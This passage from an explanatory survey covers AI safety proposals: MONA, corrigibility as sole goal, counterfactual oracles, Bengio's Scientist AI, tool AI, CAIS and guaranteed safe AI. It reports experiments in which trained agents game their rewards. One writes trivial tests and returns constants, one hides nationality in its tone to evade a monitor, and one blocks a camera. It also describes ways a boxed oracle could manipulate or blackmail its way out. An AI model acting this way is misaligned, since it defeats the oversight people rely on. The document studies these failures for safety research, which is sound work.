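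Farquhar and colleagues use a simple causal model to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof does not answer Yudkowsky's objection for a single step, because the agent still gains if it can make the overseer overrate its current action.

They tested the method in three environments. In each language-model test, they gave both kinds of training the same rewards. In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used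 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

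The second test used simulated loan applications. The model first summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

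MONA agents scored close to that limit, and ordinary agents exceeded it. Both kinds received almost no penalties from the monitor, averaging less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agents had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. Each method had five training runs. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agents still concealed it, probably because the model was reluctant to mention it before training.

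The third test used a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole, but the one-step MONA agent did not. In another version, the researchers started with a neural network that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

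These results show that the method can remove a particular incentive, even one the overseer fails to detect. They are weaker evidence about a capable general agent, because the language-model tests had only two steps and the researchers designed all three environments to contain a profitable hack. Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce the stable collusion the researchers had expected.

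### What the approval may depend on

The overseer must judge whether a step looks useful without seeing what it leads to. In a variation on the loan test, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval score. The agent again learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, because the fixed model responded to it. Hugh was allowed to use hindsight in his ratings, which would make him better informed but could also bring back the incentive to exploit outcomes he doesn't understand.

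Delegating the judgement to a better predictor has a similar weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward without ever mentioning that the agent was cheating. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best overseer will often be one who estimates how useful an action is but need not be able to carry out the whole plan.

### What MONA gives up

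A MONA agent will not learn a brilliant plan if its overseer can't see the plan's merit. The MONA paper gives the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty producing it, which is a concrete example of Christiano's limit on foresight.

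The loss in performance need not be as large as the example suggests. MONA finds the best possible policy when approval is ideal. If approval is instead based on how an expert works, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better. An agent could therefore exceed human performance while taking only steps that people could evaluate.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming test, an agent could read its own test cases and write code that returned the expected answer for each. Another example is flattering a user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that people can judge it and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it. Nobody knows how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

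MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model could still pursue long-term aims it acquired in some other way, or learn a harmful sequence of actions by accident. The researchers prefer better monitoring to MONA for current systems, but they expect this to change as systems become able to evade detection. For instance, an agent trained to make money might discover ransomware, and ordinary training against a code scanner might then teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval.

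### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), in which an AGI's one overriding goal would be to keep a designated person or group, the "principal", able to guide, correct and control it. Most designs would add corrigibility, or readiness for correction, to a system that also has other goals, and those goals give it a reason to resist changes. A CAST system would have no other goals to protect, so it would paint a car because its principal asked, and stop if the principal changed their mind.

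Unlike a bounded task such as finishing the car by five o'clock, Harms's aim has no natural end, because the principal may need help for as long as the system runs. The limit comes from the principal's continuing control, so a mistake in defining "control" could matter more than a mistake in describing one job. A system that misunderstood the aim might gather resources on the principal's behalf or protect the principal from influences they would welcome. Harms hoped, much as Christiano did, that a system whose aim was nearly right would help people find and repair its remaining flaws.

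In 2025, Ram Potham and Harms proposed experiments to train language models towards this target and test whether the behaviour holds as the models get larger. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not show that the training works. Even if it did work, the moral hazard of a task AGI would remain.

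## The case for a predictor with no goals of its own

Task AGIs, act-based agents and corrigible agents all act on the world, so their designers have to limit what they do. Another approach is to build an oracle, which only answers questions, and let its users decide what to do with the answers. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a recent version of this idea. Its developers would train it to estimate how likely statements are to be true, using a method meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

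### Why a sealed oracle can still do harm

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system. The obvious precaution is "boxing", or sealing the system off from everything except one channel for its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box and pointed out that the answers still reach people outside it. An oracle might use its answers to persuade, bribe or blackmail those people, or give an innocent-looking answer whose effects eventually lead to its release.

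Even an oracle rewarded only for correct predictions has a reason to manipulate people, because it can phrase its answers to make them come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the opposite, a warning that helps them prevent what it predicts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed making an oracle's reward independent of the effects of its answer. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anybody reads the answer. The reward is therefore *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 if nobody sees the answer and 0 otherwise, and *S* measures accuracy, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader to let it out of its box. One suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)²,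 where *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the true figure. The best answer is then the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

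*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram. The actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring. Somebody must also settle each question even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. For example, asking whether a treatment works is useless unless doctors test it in those cases. And nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after a hidden answer, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

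Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design allows only answers from a short list, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. People do read these answers, so self-fulfilling predictions remain possible. Splitting a long answer between several oracles can also undo the protection that short answers give, since one five-bit answer might be safe while two together form a dangerous message. An even narrower oracle would only report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to Arbital's *Oracle*, developers might manage to build that safely, but it isn't clear how anyone would use it to save the world.

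### Why Bengio wants to remove agency

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that gets its highest reward by escaping. Bengio wants to avoid creating such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, whereas a boxed AI has some because it can influence the people who talk to it.

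They argue that both usual training methods can produce dangerous agency. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for achieving goals, which gives it a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources and influence. If it could seize control of its own reward, it would have even more reason to stop people from switching it off. Training on human writing teaches a system to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive each other. Human failings would be much more dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities that could run many copies of itself.

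Clearer instructions might not be enough, because a powerful planner could exploit a small ambiguity in its goal, or a system could learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Bengio and his co-authors accept that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which an extreme harm of unknown probability is reason enough to look for a safer approach.

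A Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. If two theories are equally probable given the evidence, and one gives a reactor a 1 per cent chance of failing while the other gives it 21 per cent, the inference machine should answer 11 per cent. People could use such estimates to plan experiments or to check another AI system's proposed action.

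Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. Those probabilities could still be badly wrong about the world if the data are poor.

### Separating claims from facts

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analysed one component of this plan, the Predictor, mathematically. Given a statement *y* and some context *x*, the Predictor returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Its target is *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a prior (a set of initial beliefs) and a fixed dataset of *n* records. They call the Predictor honest if it aims only at this target, whatever effects its answers might have. An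 honest answer can still be false.

An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so it learns what people tend to write. For a Scientist AI, developers would first convert most text into records of claims, each with its source and date. They would enter only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. For example, they would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in a 2025 FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is true because the society did state this, but the Predictor would still have to judge whether the statement itself is true.

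Another component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one. If the record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. The Predictor therefore has to learn separate probabilities for X and for someone claiming X. For harder questions, the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, similar to the steps in a proof sketch. The system then averages the Predictor's answers over several sets of these statements.

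Suppose a manufacturer advertises that its new drug prevents migraines. The Predictor starts with a 30 per cent probability that the drug works. It estimates that the manufacturer would run the advertisement with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the advertisement raises the probability that the drug works to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39 per cent. Trial measurements in the dataset, which are eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, raise it to about 84 per cent. The probability that the manufacturer *claimed* the drug works stays close to 100 per cent throughout.

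Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail over other explanations because one fact can account for many claims across different sources and languages. A system that imitated the claims would have to account for each separately. They support this premise informally and want researchers to test it. It looks weakest where everyone repeats the same mistake, because a shared textbook would explain the agreement as well as the truth would. The Predictor would need other evidence to tell which explanation was correct.

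### Keeping consequences out of training

Training must also not depend on how the Predictor's answers would affect the world, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but they may not reward it, adjust it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its answers. This rules out training on users' approval. It also rules out picking the version that made the fewest errors after release, since a version could reduce its errors by making the world more predictable.

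The formal definition relies on symmetry. Swapping possible futures in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged turns a predictor into a counterpart. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two in the same way. Such training can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that rises or falls by one at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the number will rise, and any forecast between ¼ and ¾ becomes the real probability. All forecasts in that range are therefore correct, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy. It could steer the number towards 10 and remain perfectly accurate by forecasting a ¾ chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a ¼ chance whenever it was above.

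Swapping "up" and "down" leaves the set-up unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a rise from −5 the same probability as a fall from 5. The predictor steering towards 10 gives the rise a probability of ¾ and the fall ¼, so it fails the test. A predictor steering towards 0 would pass, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The test therefore gives only partial protection. How much depends on how many symmetries of this kind the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

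Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal probabilities *P*ₙ have the required symmetry. A network partway through training almost certainly won't, because its errors will be asymmetric. They therefore require only the *training* to be consequence-invariant and use a separate argument to deal with the errors.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

The Predictor returns only probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, controls their release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much that answer would raise the probability of a harmful event *H*, which people have described in words. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

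It measures the increase in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the migraine example, suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of serious injuries if the answer stays hidden and a 0.2 per cent chance if the system releases it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer and a threshold of 1 allows it. An increase from one in a million to two in a million would count the same, unless the designers set a floor on such small probabilities.

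The guardrail uses the same Predictor, so it fails whenever the Predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers over a whole deployment would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit, *A*_safe, compared with never answering. They calculate this increase from the ideal probabilities. Their main theorem limits the chance that training has produced such a predictor at any given step:

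probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The theorem sorts predictors into bands by "loss", a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal overall. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, that limit would rise to 1.

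The proof is that no band can have a share of dangerous predictors above *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over the bands can't exceed that product either. The important question is whether the two numbers are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell should be tiny for harms that require many consistent errors or very large ones. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments each. The guardrail would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but such a small figure depends on that assumption. Errors in a neural network can have a common cause. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone,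 might produce all 10,000.

They expect *C*_bad to be small because training contains no signal that picks out dangerous predictors, so their share could increase only by accident. But they acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can fail if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

The argument also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to steer the system towards harm, and that a predictor with ideal probabilities would be safe behind the guardrail. The rule for single answers doesn't ensure this safety, because many slightly risky answers could add up to a large risk. The theorem doesn't cover harm from an honest mistake or from a person who misuses an honest answer.

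### What has a proof, and what has a test

Bengio and colleagues proved that the bound holds if their assumption about *C*_bad is true. They also proved that unjustifiably confident answers become rare as training continues, provided the Predictor approaches the ideal probabilities. A simpler result, which doesn't need *C*_bad, is that with enough computing power a guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the ideal probabilities. This gives little reassurance about a system with a realistic amount of computing power, which is why the main theorem covers every step of training.

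Nobody has proved that either *R*_shell or *C*_bad is small, and nobody can calculate them directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. Sampling networks with random settings wouldn't help much, because they almost never predict well, and developers would only deploy one that does.

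Much of the system is still a specification. The paper lists what a program for separating claims from facts must do, but gives no complete algorithm. It also reports no trained Scientist AI and leaves tests of its assumptions about language and accuracy to future work. Developers would not start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think adapting one could be a useful experiment. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, has had a toy test on the 26 invented companies, which shows how the scoring rule works but gives little evidence about whether a highly capable system would try to manipulate its readers.

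### The objections that Bengio and colleagues answer

Bengio and colleagues argue that the design doesn't require a view on whether moral claims can be true or false, because the Predictor can learn from statements such as "A said that torture is wrong", which are true or false whatever one thinks about morality. They don't promise that the system will discover moral truth.

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data consist of claims, so the Predictor might get too little practice at judging facts. Under the proposal, the Explainer provides this practice by turning every claim into a question about whether the claim is true. Exact Bayesian inference is also impossible with limited computing power, so the proposal calls for the system to leave wide safety margins and withhold answers when it is very uncertain.

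Another objection is that a capable system trained to reduce its errors would learn to influence what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the dataset is fixed, so influencing the future can't improve the system's score. Developers may record later events, including the effects of the system's answers, but only to train a future version. This reply works for a single training run, but a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would bring back the feedback that the fixed dataset excludes.

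Training might also produce an "inner optimiser", a goal-directed process inside the network that nobody intended. The main response to this risk is the safety bound, which counts harmful patterns of error whatever their cause. The bound is only as convincing as the claims that *R*_shell and *C*_bad are small.

A network might also have learned something that doesn't show in its answers. Researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Under the Scientist AI design, the Explainer must state its reasons in plain language, and the Predictor must give a probability for each one. A hidden plan should therefore either appear in the explanations or make the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, since a network might contain information that it can't express in words.

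A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In that case, the scaffold searches for a forecast that will still be right after people react to it, such as 10.5 for the invented company. If several qualify, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none does, it can release the one that comes closest.

Finally, a competitive AI system may have to run experiments, search databases and use other tools. Bengio and colleagues would leave this work to the scaffold or to people, so that the Predictor itself still has no goals. Whether this works depends on how much of the system's skill comes from the Predictor alone.

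### How agency could return

One criticism of oracles, older than the Scientist AI proposal, is that intelligence already involves a goal. A short version appears in the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* wiki page. According to this argument, few of the many things an oracle could believe are correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process is an optimiser whose goal is correct beliefs.

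Bengio could accept this, since training a Scientist AI does optimise something. But unlike a goal about the future, fitting a fixed set of records gives a system no reason to change the world. The criticism has more force when computing power is limited. To judge whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a system may have to choose which intermediate results to try, abandon unpromising ones and decide which calculation to run next. The Explainer would do some of this. If another learned component chose which tools to use, Bengio and colleagues would judge its choices by whether they improved the Predictor's fit to the ideal probabilities. That component would be pursuing a goal, though a narrow one, and their theorem doesn't cover it. Highly skilled prediction probably does need some goal-directed search. Nobody has shown that such search must give a system aims beyond answering the question,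 or ruled out that it could.

The scaffold could bring agency back more directly. For instance, if it gets possible actions from another AI and carries out those that the guardrail allows, the complete system can be an agent even though its Predictor isn't. Even a scaffold that only publishes forecasts must sometimes choose between futures. In the example of the rising and falling number, every forecast between ¼ and ¾ would come true, so the rule for choosing a forecast also determines where the number tends to go. People can read this rule, which is an advantage over an ordinary agent, but they would lose much of that advantage if developers replaced the rule with a learned program.

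*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* recommends a simple rule that AGIs may only display output on a screen. Outside inspectors might be able to verify compliance. Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents gives up that safeguard, because the agents then act instead of people, and the inspectors have to trust the guardrail's estimates of harm.

A guardrail for agents also needs a better definition of harm, *H*. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining *H* well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can use an imperfect definition because they don't train the Predictor to find ways around it. But an agent searching for actions the guardrail would accept might still find ways around the definition.

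People could also turn the Predictor into an agent on purpose, just as they could use Bostrom's oracle as a genie. In the method Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, the user reports the result of each action before asking for the next. A short program could do this in the user's place. According to *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, an oracle is likely to be harder to turn into an agent than the alternatives, though the barrier is probably not high and may not exist at all. To prevent this misuse, Bengio and his co-authors rely on technical guardrails, security and the law. The guardrail is separate from the Predictor, so anyone who obtained a copy of the Predictor could run it without one.

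## The case for limiting domain, generality or autonomy

A Scientist AI would use a new training method to keep goals out of a general system. Other proposals would limit how much a system can do on its own, how many subjects it can handle, or how capable it is. Most software already has limits like these, and the proposals' supporters would like advanced AI to keep them.

### Tool AI

The best-known early version of this argument came from a critic of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to the institute. He estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would end in catastrophe, and criticised the institute for overlooking a safer option.

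He compared two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores possible routes by distance and traffic, shows the best one and lets the driver accept it or change the settings. Programmers can build either version whenever the calculation is a separate step from the action. IBM's Watson, for example, gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores.

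Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which he thought people usually pictured as agents trapped in a box. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no wishes and so no reason to trick anyone. He believed a tool-AGI was possible and should be the default expectation. Researchers could also use one to help test a goal safely before giving that goal to an agent.

He answered three objections he expected. If AGI required a self-improving program, developers could stop it after a set number of rounds and keep the result as a new tool. If the tool needed more data, it could report what to collect and why, and people could gradually stop reviewing these requests once they had enough experience to know this was safe. And if somebody built an agent anyway to gain power quickly, that person would probably ignore any theory of Friendly AI too, so he saw better security as the remedy.

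Yudkowsky replied within a few months, accepting that a tool might be the best design but denying that this was obvious or that it would make alignment research unnecessary. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action and reports the best. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a system solving general problems would have far too many plans to check, so it would have to invent shortcuts. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that one position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own code.

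Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying the answer was a simple step. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. People may have no way to check a tool's claim that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Designers might then require explanations that people can understand, but a system that chooses explanations by their effect on the reader can go badly wrong. In an example he took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

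This failure depends on scoring an answer by what happens after somebody reads it, which Karnofsky's tool does not do. But developers still have to build the step that displays the tool's results. If they train that step on whether users like its reports or act on them, they create the incentive that Karnofsky thought a tool would lack. Bengio and colleagues later excluded this kind of feedback from their Predictor's training for the same reason.

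Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without asking, such as a car's software adjusting the fuel mixture or a trading program placing orders within microseconds. Language models have since made tools and agents even harder to distinguish. A chatbot that only answers questions is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, and a very general one, but a developer can connect the same model to a web browser and a command line and let it carry out its own suggestions. Separating the calculation from the action makes a tool easy to build and also easy to convert into an agent.

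### General ability as a collection of services

Karnofsky still pictured one very capable program. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that general ability need not belong to any single system, and called the alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a letter, designing an aircraft wing and checking the design for faults could be three services, provided by three systems. The collection is general because it includes development services, which build and test a new system when no existing one can do a job.

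In Drexler's model, services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, produces another text and stops. Broad knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its translations without giving it any goal beyond translating. Drexler therefore limits the task but allows as much knowledge as the task needs, which avoids the difficulty of removing knowledge of one subject from a general system.

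Drexler supports this with Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it also allows such a machine to have a small goal. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would only get in the way of translating a letter. Developers who select systems for efficiency as well as quality will tend to weed out any that work on other things.

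This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that a system would keep adding coats of pink paint, because each extra coat now counts against it. However, it covers only what developers measure, so a system that found free computing power elsewhere would lose nothing by using it.

A service can also be limited by releasing each version as fixed software that doesn't learn from its own actions. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that send their experience to a central developer, which trains a new version, tests it and distributes it to every car. Although no car rewrites its own software, a thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one.

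Drexler uses engineering design to show how services would work together. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. The job would go roughly as follows:

1. A conversational service turns the town's words, sketches and references to earlier bridges into an informal description.
2. Another service turns the description into technical specifications, and goes back to the town to refine the objectives and constraints.
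3. A design service generates possible bridges, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. These include constraints nobody thought to mention, such as railings that a child can't slip through.
4. Models that predict human approval check for missing features and likely objections. The system explains its proposals, including how they might fail.
5. Other services screen the designs and compare them with competing ones, and the town decides whether to build.
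6. A shared library stores the useful parts of the design. Experience with the finished bridge goes to the development services, which may use it to improve later versions.

None of these components is meant to improve itself or bring about a particular state of the world. The purpose of the design work is to find out what the town wants, so the town's decisions are part of that work and human oversight need not slow it down.

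The same approach applies to much larger jobs, such as Yudkowsky's example of curing cancer. Under CAIS, separate services would model cells, plan experiments and assess proposals, rather than one system being told to cure cancer. People would still decide on funding, experiments on living subjects and treatment, much as laws and institutional rules already require. Drexler thinks people would then not have to define human welfare for a machine.

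Drexler also has a partial answer to the problem of manipulative explanations. An advisory service can look for the plan that would work best *if* the client adopted it, so it gets no credit for persuading the client. It can also present several options with different costs and risks. But he expects competition to work against this, because developers who succeed by attracting users will tend to favour systems whose advice is appealing, even when it is harmful.

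### Could the services act as one agent?

A collection of services that could design anything, plan anything and build new AI systems would have all the abilities of an AGI. The main objection to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is that the services might also act together as a single powerful agent. According to Drexler, people discussing AI safety informally had widely assumed that any system made of rational agents should be treated as a single agent.

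He thinks the case for this assumption is extremely weak. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This may be true of a single service, though often trivially, because a system that acts only once can't contradict itself, but it does not follow for a group of services. There is no standard way to combine the utility functions of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with an outcome worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

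Clients can have one AI service propose a plan and another look for flaws, and they can consult either without the other, which would be impossible with a single agent. Drexler argues that collusion between services is avoidable because a fixed function, which only turns an input into an output, can't negotiate with its critic or adjust its behaviour to serve another system's purpose.

These arguments show only that a collection of services need not be an agent. Drexler accepts that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He expects researchers to see mild forms of this early and learn from them, and he calls for more study of how to prevent it. People could also deliberately use the services to build an agent, such as one designed to make as much money as possible. Drexler considers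 this a particularly difficult problem.

His answer is most convincing for services like translation. Agents that keep notes, exchange messages and work for days are much less like fixed functions. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots, even when one has the job of criticising another. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists undesirable collusion among the risks of multi-agent systems. It reports that researchers have found ways to train agents to cooperate more reliably, but that developers have yet to apply these methods to frontier systems.

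### Keeping one of three properties low

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can keep control of powerful AI systems that are strong in only one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow such systems but says developers should not build ones that combine all three properties. He recommends legal limits on computing power and especially strict liability for systems that have all three. The Singapore Consensus, which uses his three-part scheme for AGI, also says that these systems are the hardest to align or control.

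The claim is more convincing for some pairs than for others. The self-driving car is an easy case because it can only drive. Bengio and his co-authors aimed their 2025 warning mainly at generalist agents, which would act across almost all the tasks people do. By their account of agency, a narrow agent is less dangerous partly because it can take fewer actions. But the danger also depends heavily on the domain. A system that only breaks into computers is narrow by most definitions, yet its skill could give it access to nearly everything else.

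A general, intelligent system with little autonomy is an oracle or a tool, but its users can turn it into an agent. Whether Aguirre's limit holds would then depend on what users do as well as what developers build.

### What the limits cost

The Singapore Consensus notes that the leading AI systems have become more autonomous, more general and more intelligent. It describes many techniques for limiting these properties in systems that perform safety-critical functions, but warns that the techniques are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

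Developers can limit an agent's autonomy by "sandboxing" it, which restricts the ways it can affect the world. In July 2025, an agent without such limits deleted a software company's entire codebase. A sandbox that stops an agent from changing the code can prevent that kind of accident, but it also stops the agent from repairing the code. The contributors identify this trade-off between capability and security for agents generally.

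One proposed way to limit generality is "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in dangerous fields such as biological weapons. It can make models safer, but it also removes some beneficial uses of the same knowledge and is often easy to reverse. The best tamper-resistant methods have withstood only a few hundred steps of further training aimed at restoring the lost ability.

Filtering the original training data works better in at least one case. Removing text about biological hazards before training produced a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models treated afterwards. However, experiments with training data are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results, and nobody yet knows which other abilities filtering can remove effectively.

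Both techniques are useful against particular kinds of misuse, but they leave most of a model's generality intact and so fall far short of turning an AGI into a narrow system. A model without knowledge of dangerous viruses may still be able to write software, run a business and persuade people.

The remaining option is to limit intelligence by using a system only as capable as the job requires. This can reduce risk and also save computing power, since many people ask chatbots for simple facts or summaries, which don't need the most advanced model. But someone can divide a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions, so limiting each answer doesn't necessarily limit what they can do with the answers combined.

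### Checking a policy before anyone uses it

All these methods reduce what a system can do without proving that what remains is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes designs meant to provide such a proof, or at least a bound on the risk. In each design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both and produces a certificate that others can audit.

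In a task-specific version, developers would train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for one job. Suppose a city wants an AI to operate the gates of a reservoir. The world model would cover rainfall, inflow and how the gates respond. The specification might require that the chance of flooding the valley stay below one in a million per year. The city would use the policy only if the verifier could show that it met this requirement in the world model. This could work even if nobody could interpret the network, because the verifier only has to establish what the network's actions would do.

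This reverses the usual burden of proof. Testers normally look for failures and approve a system unless they find too many, but here a policy can't be used until somebody has shown it is acceptable. Limiting the job also helps, because a model of one reservoir is much easier to write and check than a model of everything an AGI might affect.

The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model omits landslides, the verifier can correctly certify a policy that fails when a landslide blocks a gate. If the specification covers flooding but not drinking water, the safest policy under it may be to keep the reservoir empty. Both problems are much harder when the system deals with people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how a population will react to a plan. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem in defining harm for their guardrail, although a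 specification for one reservoir can be far shorter than a general definition of harm.

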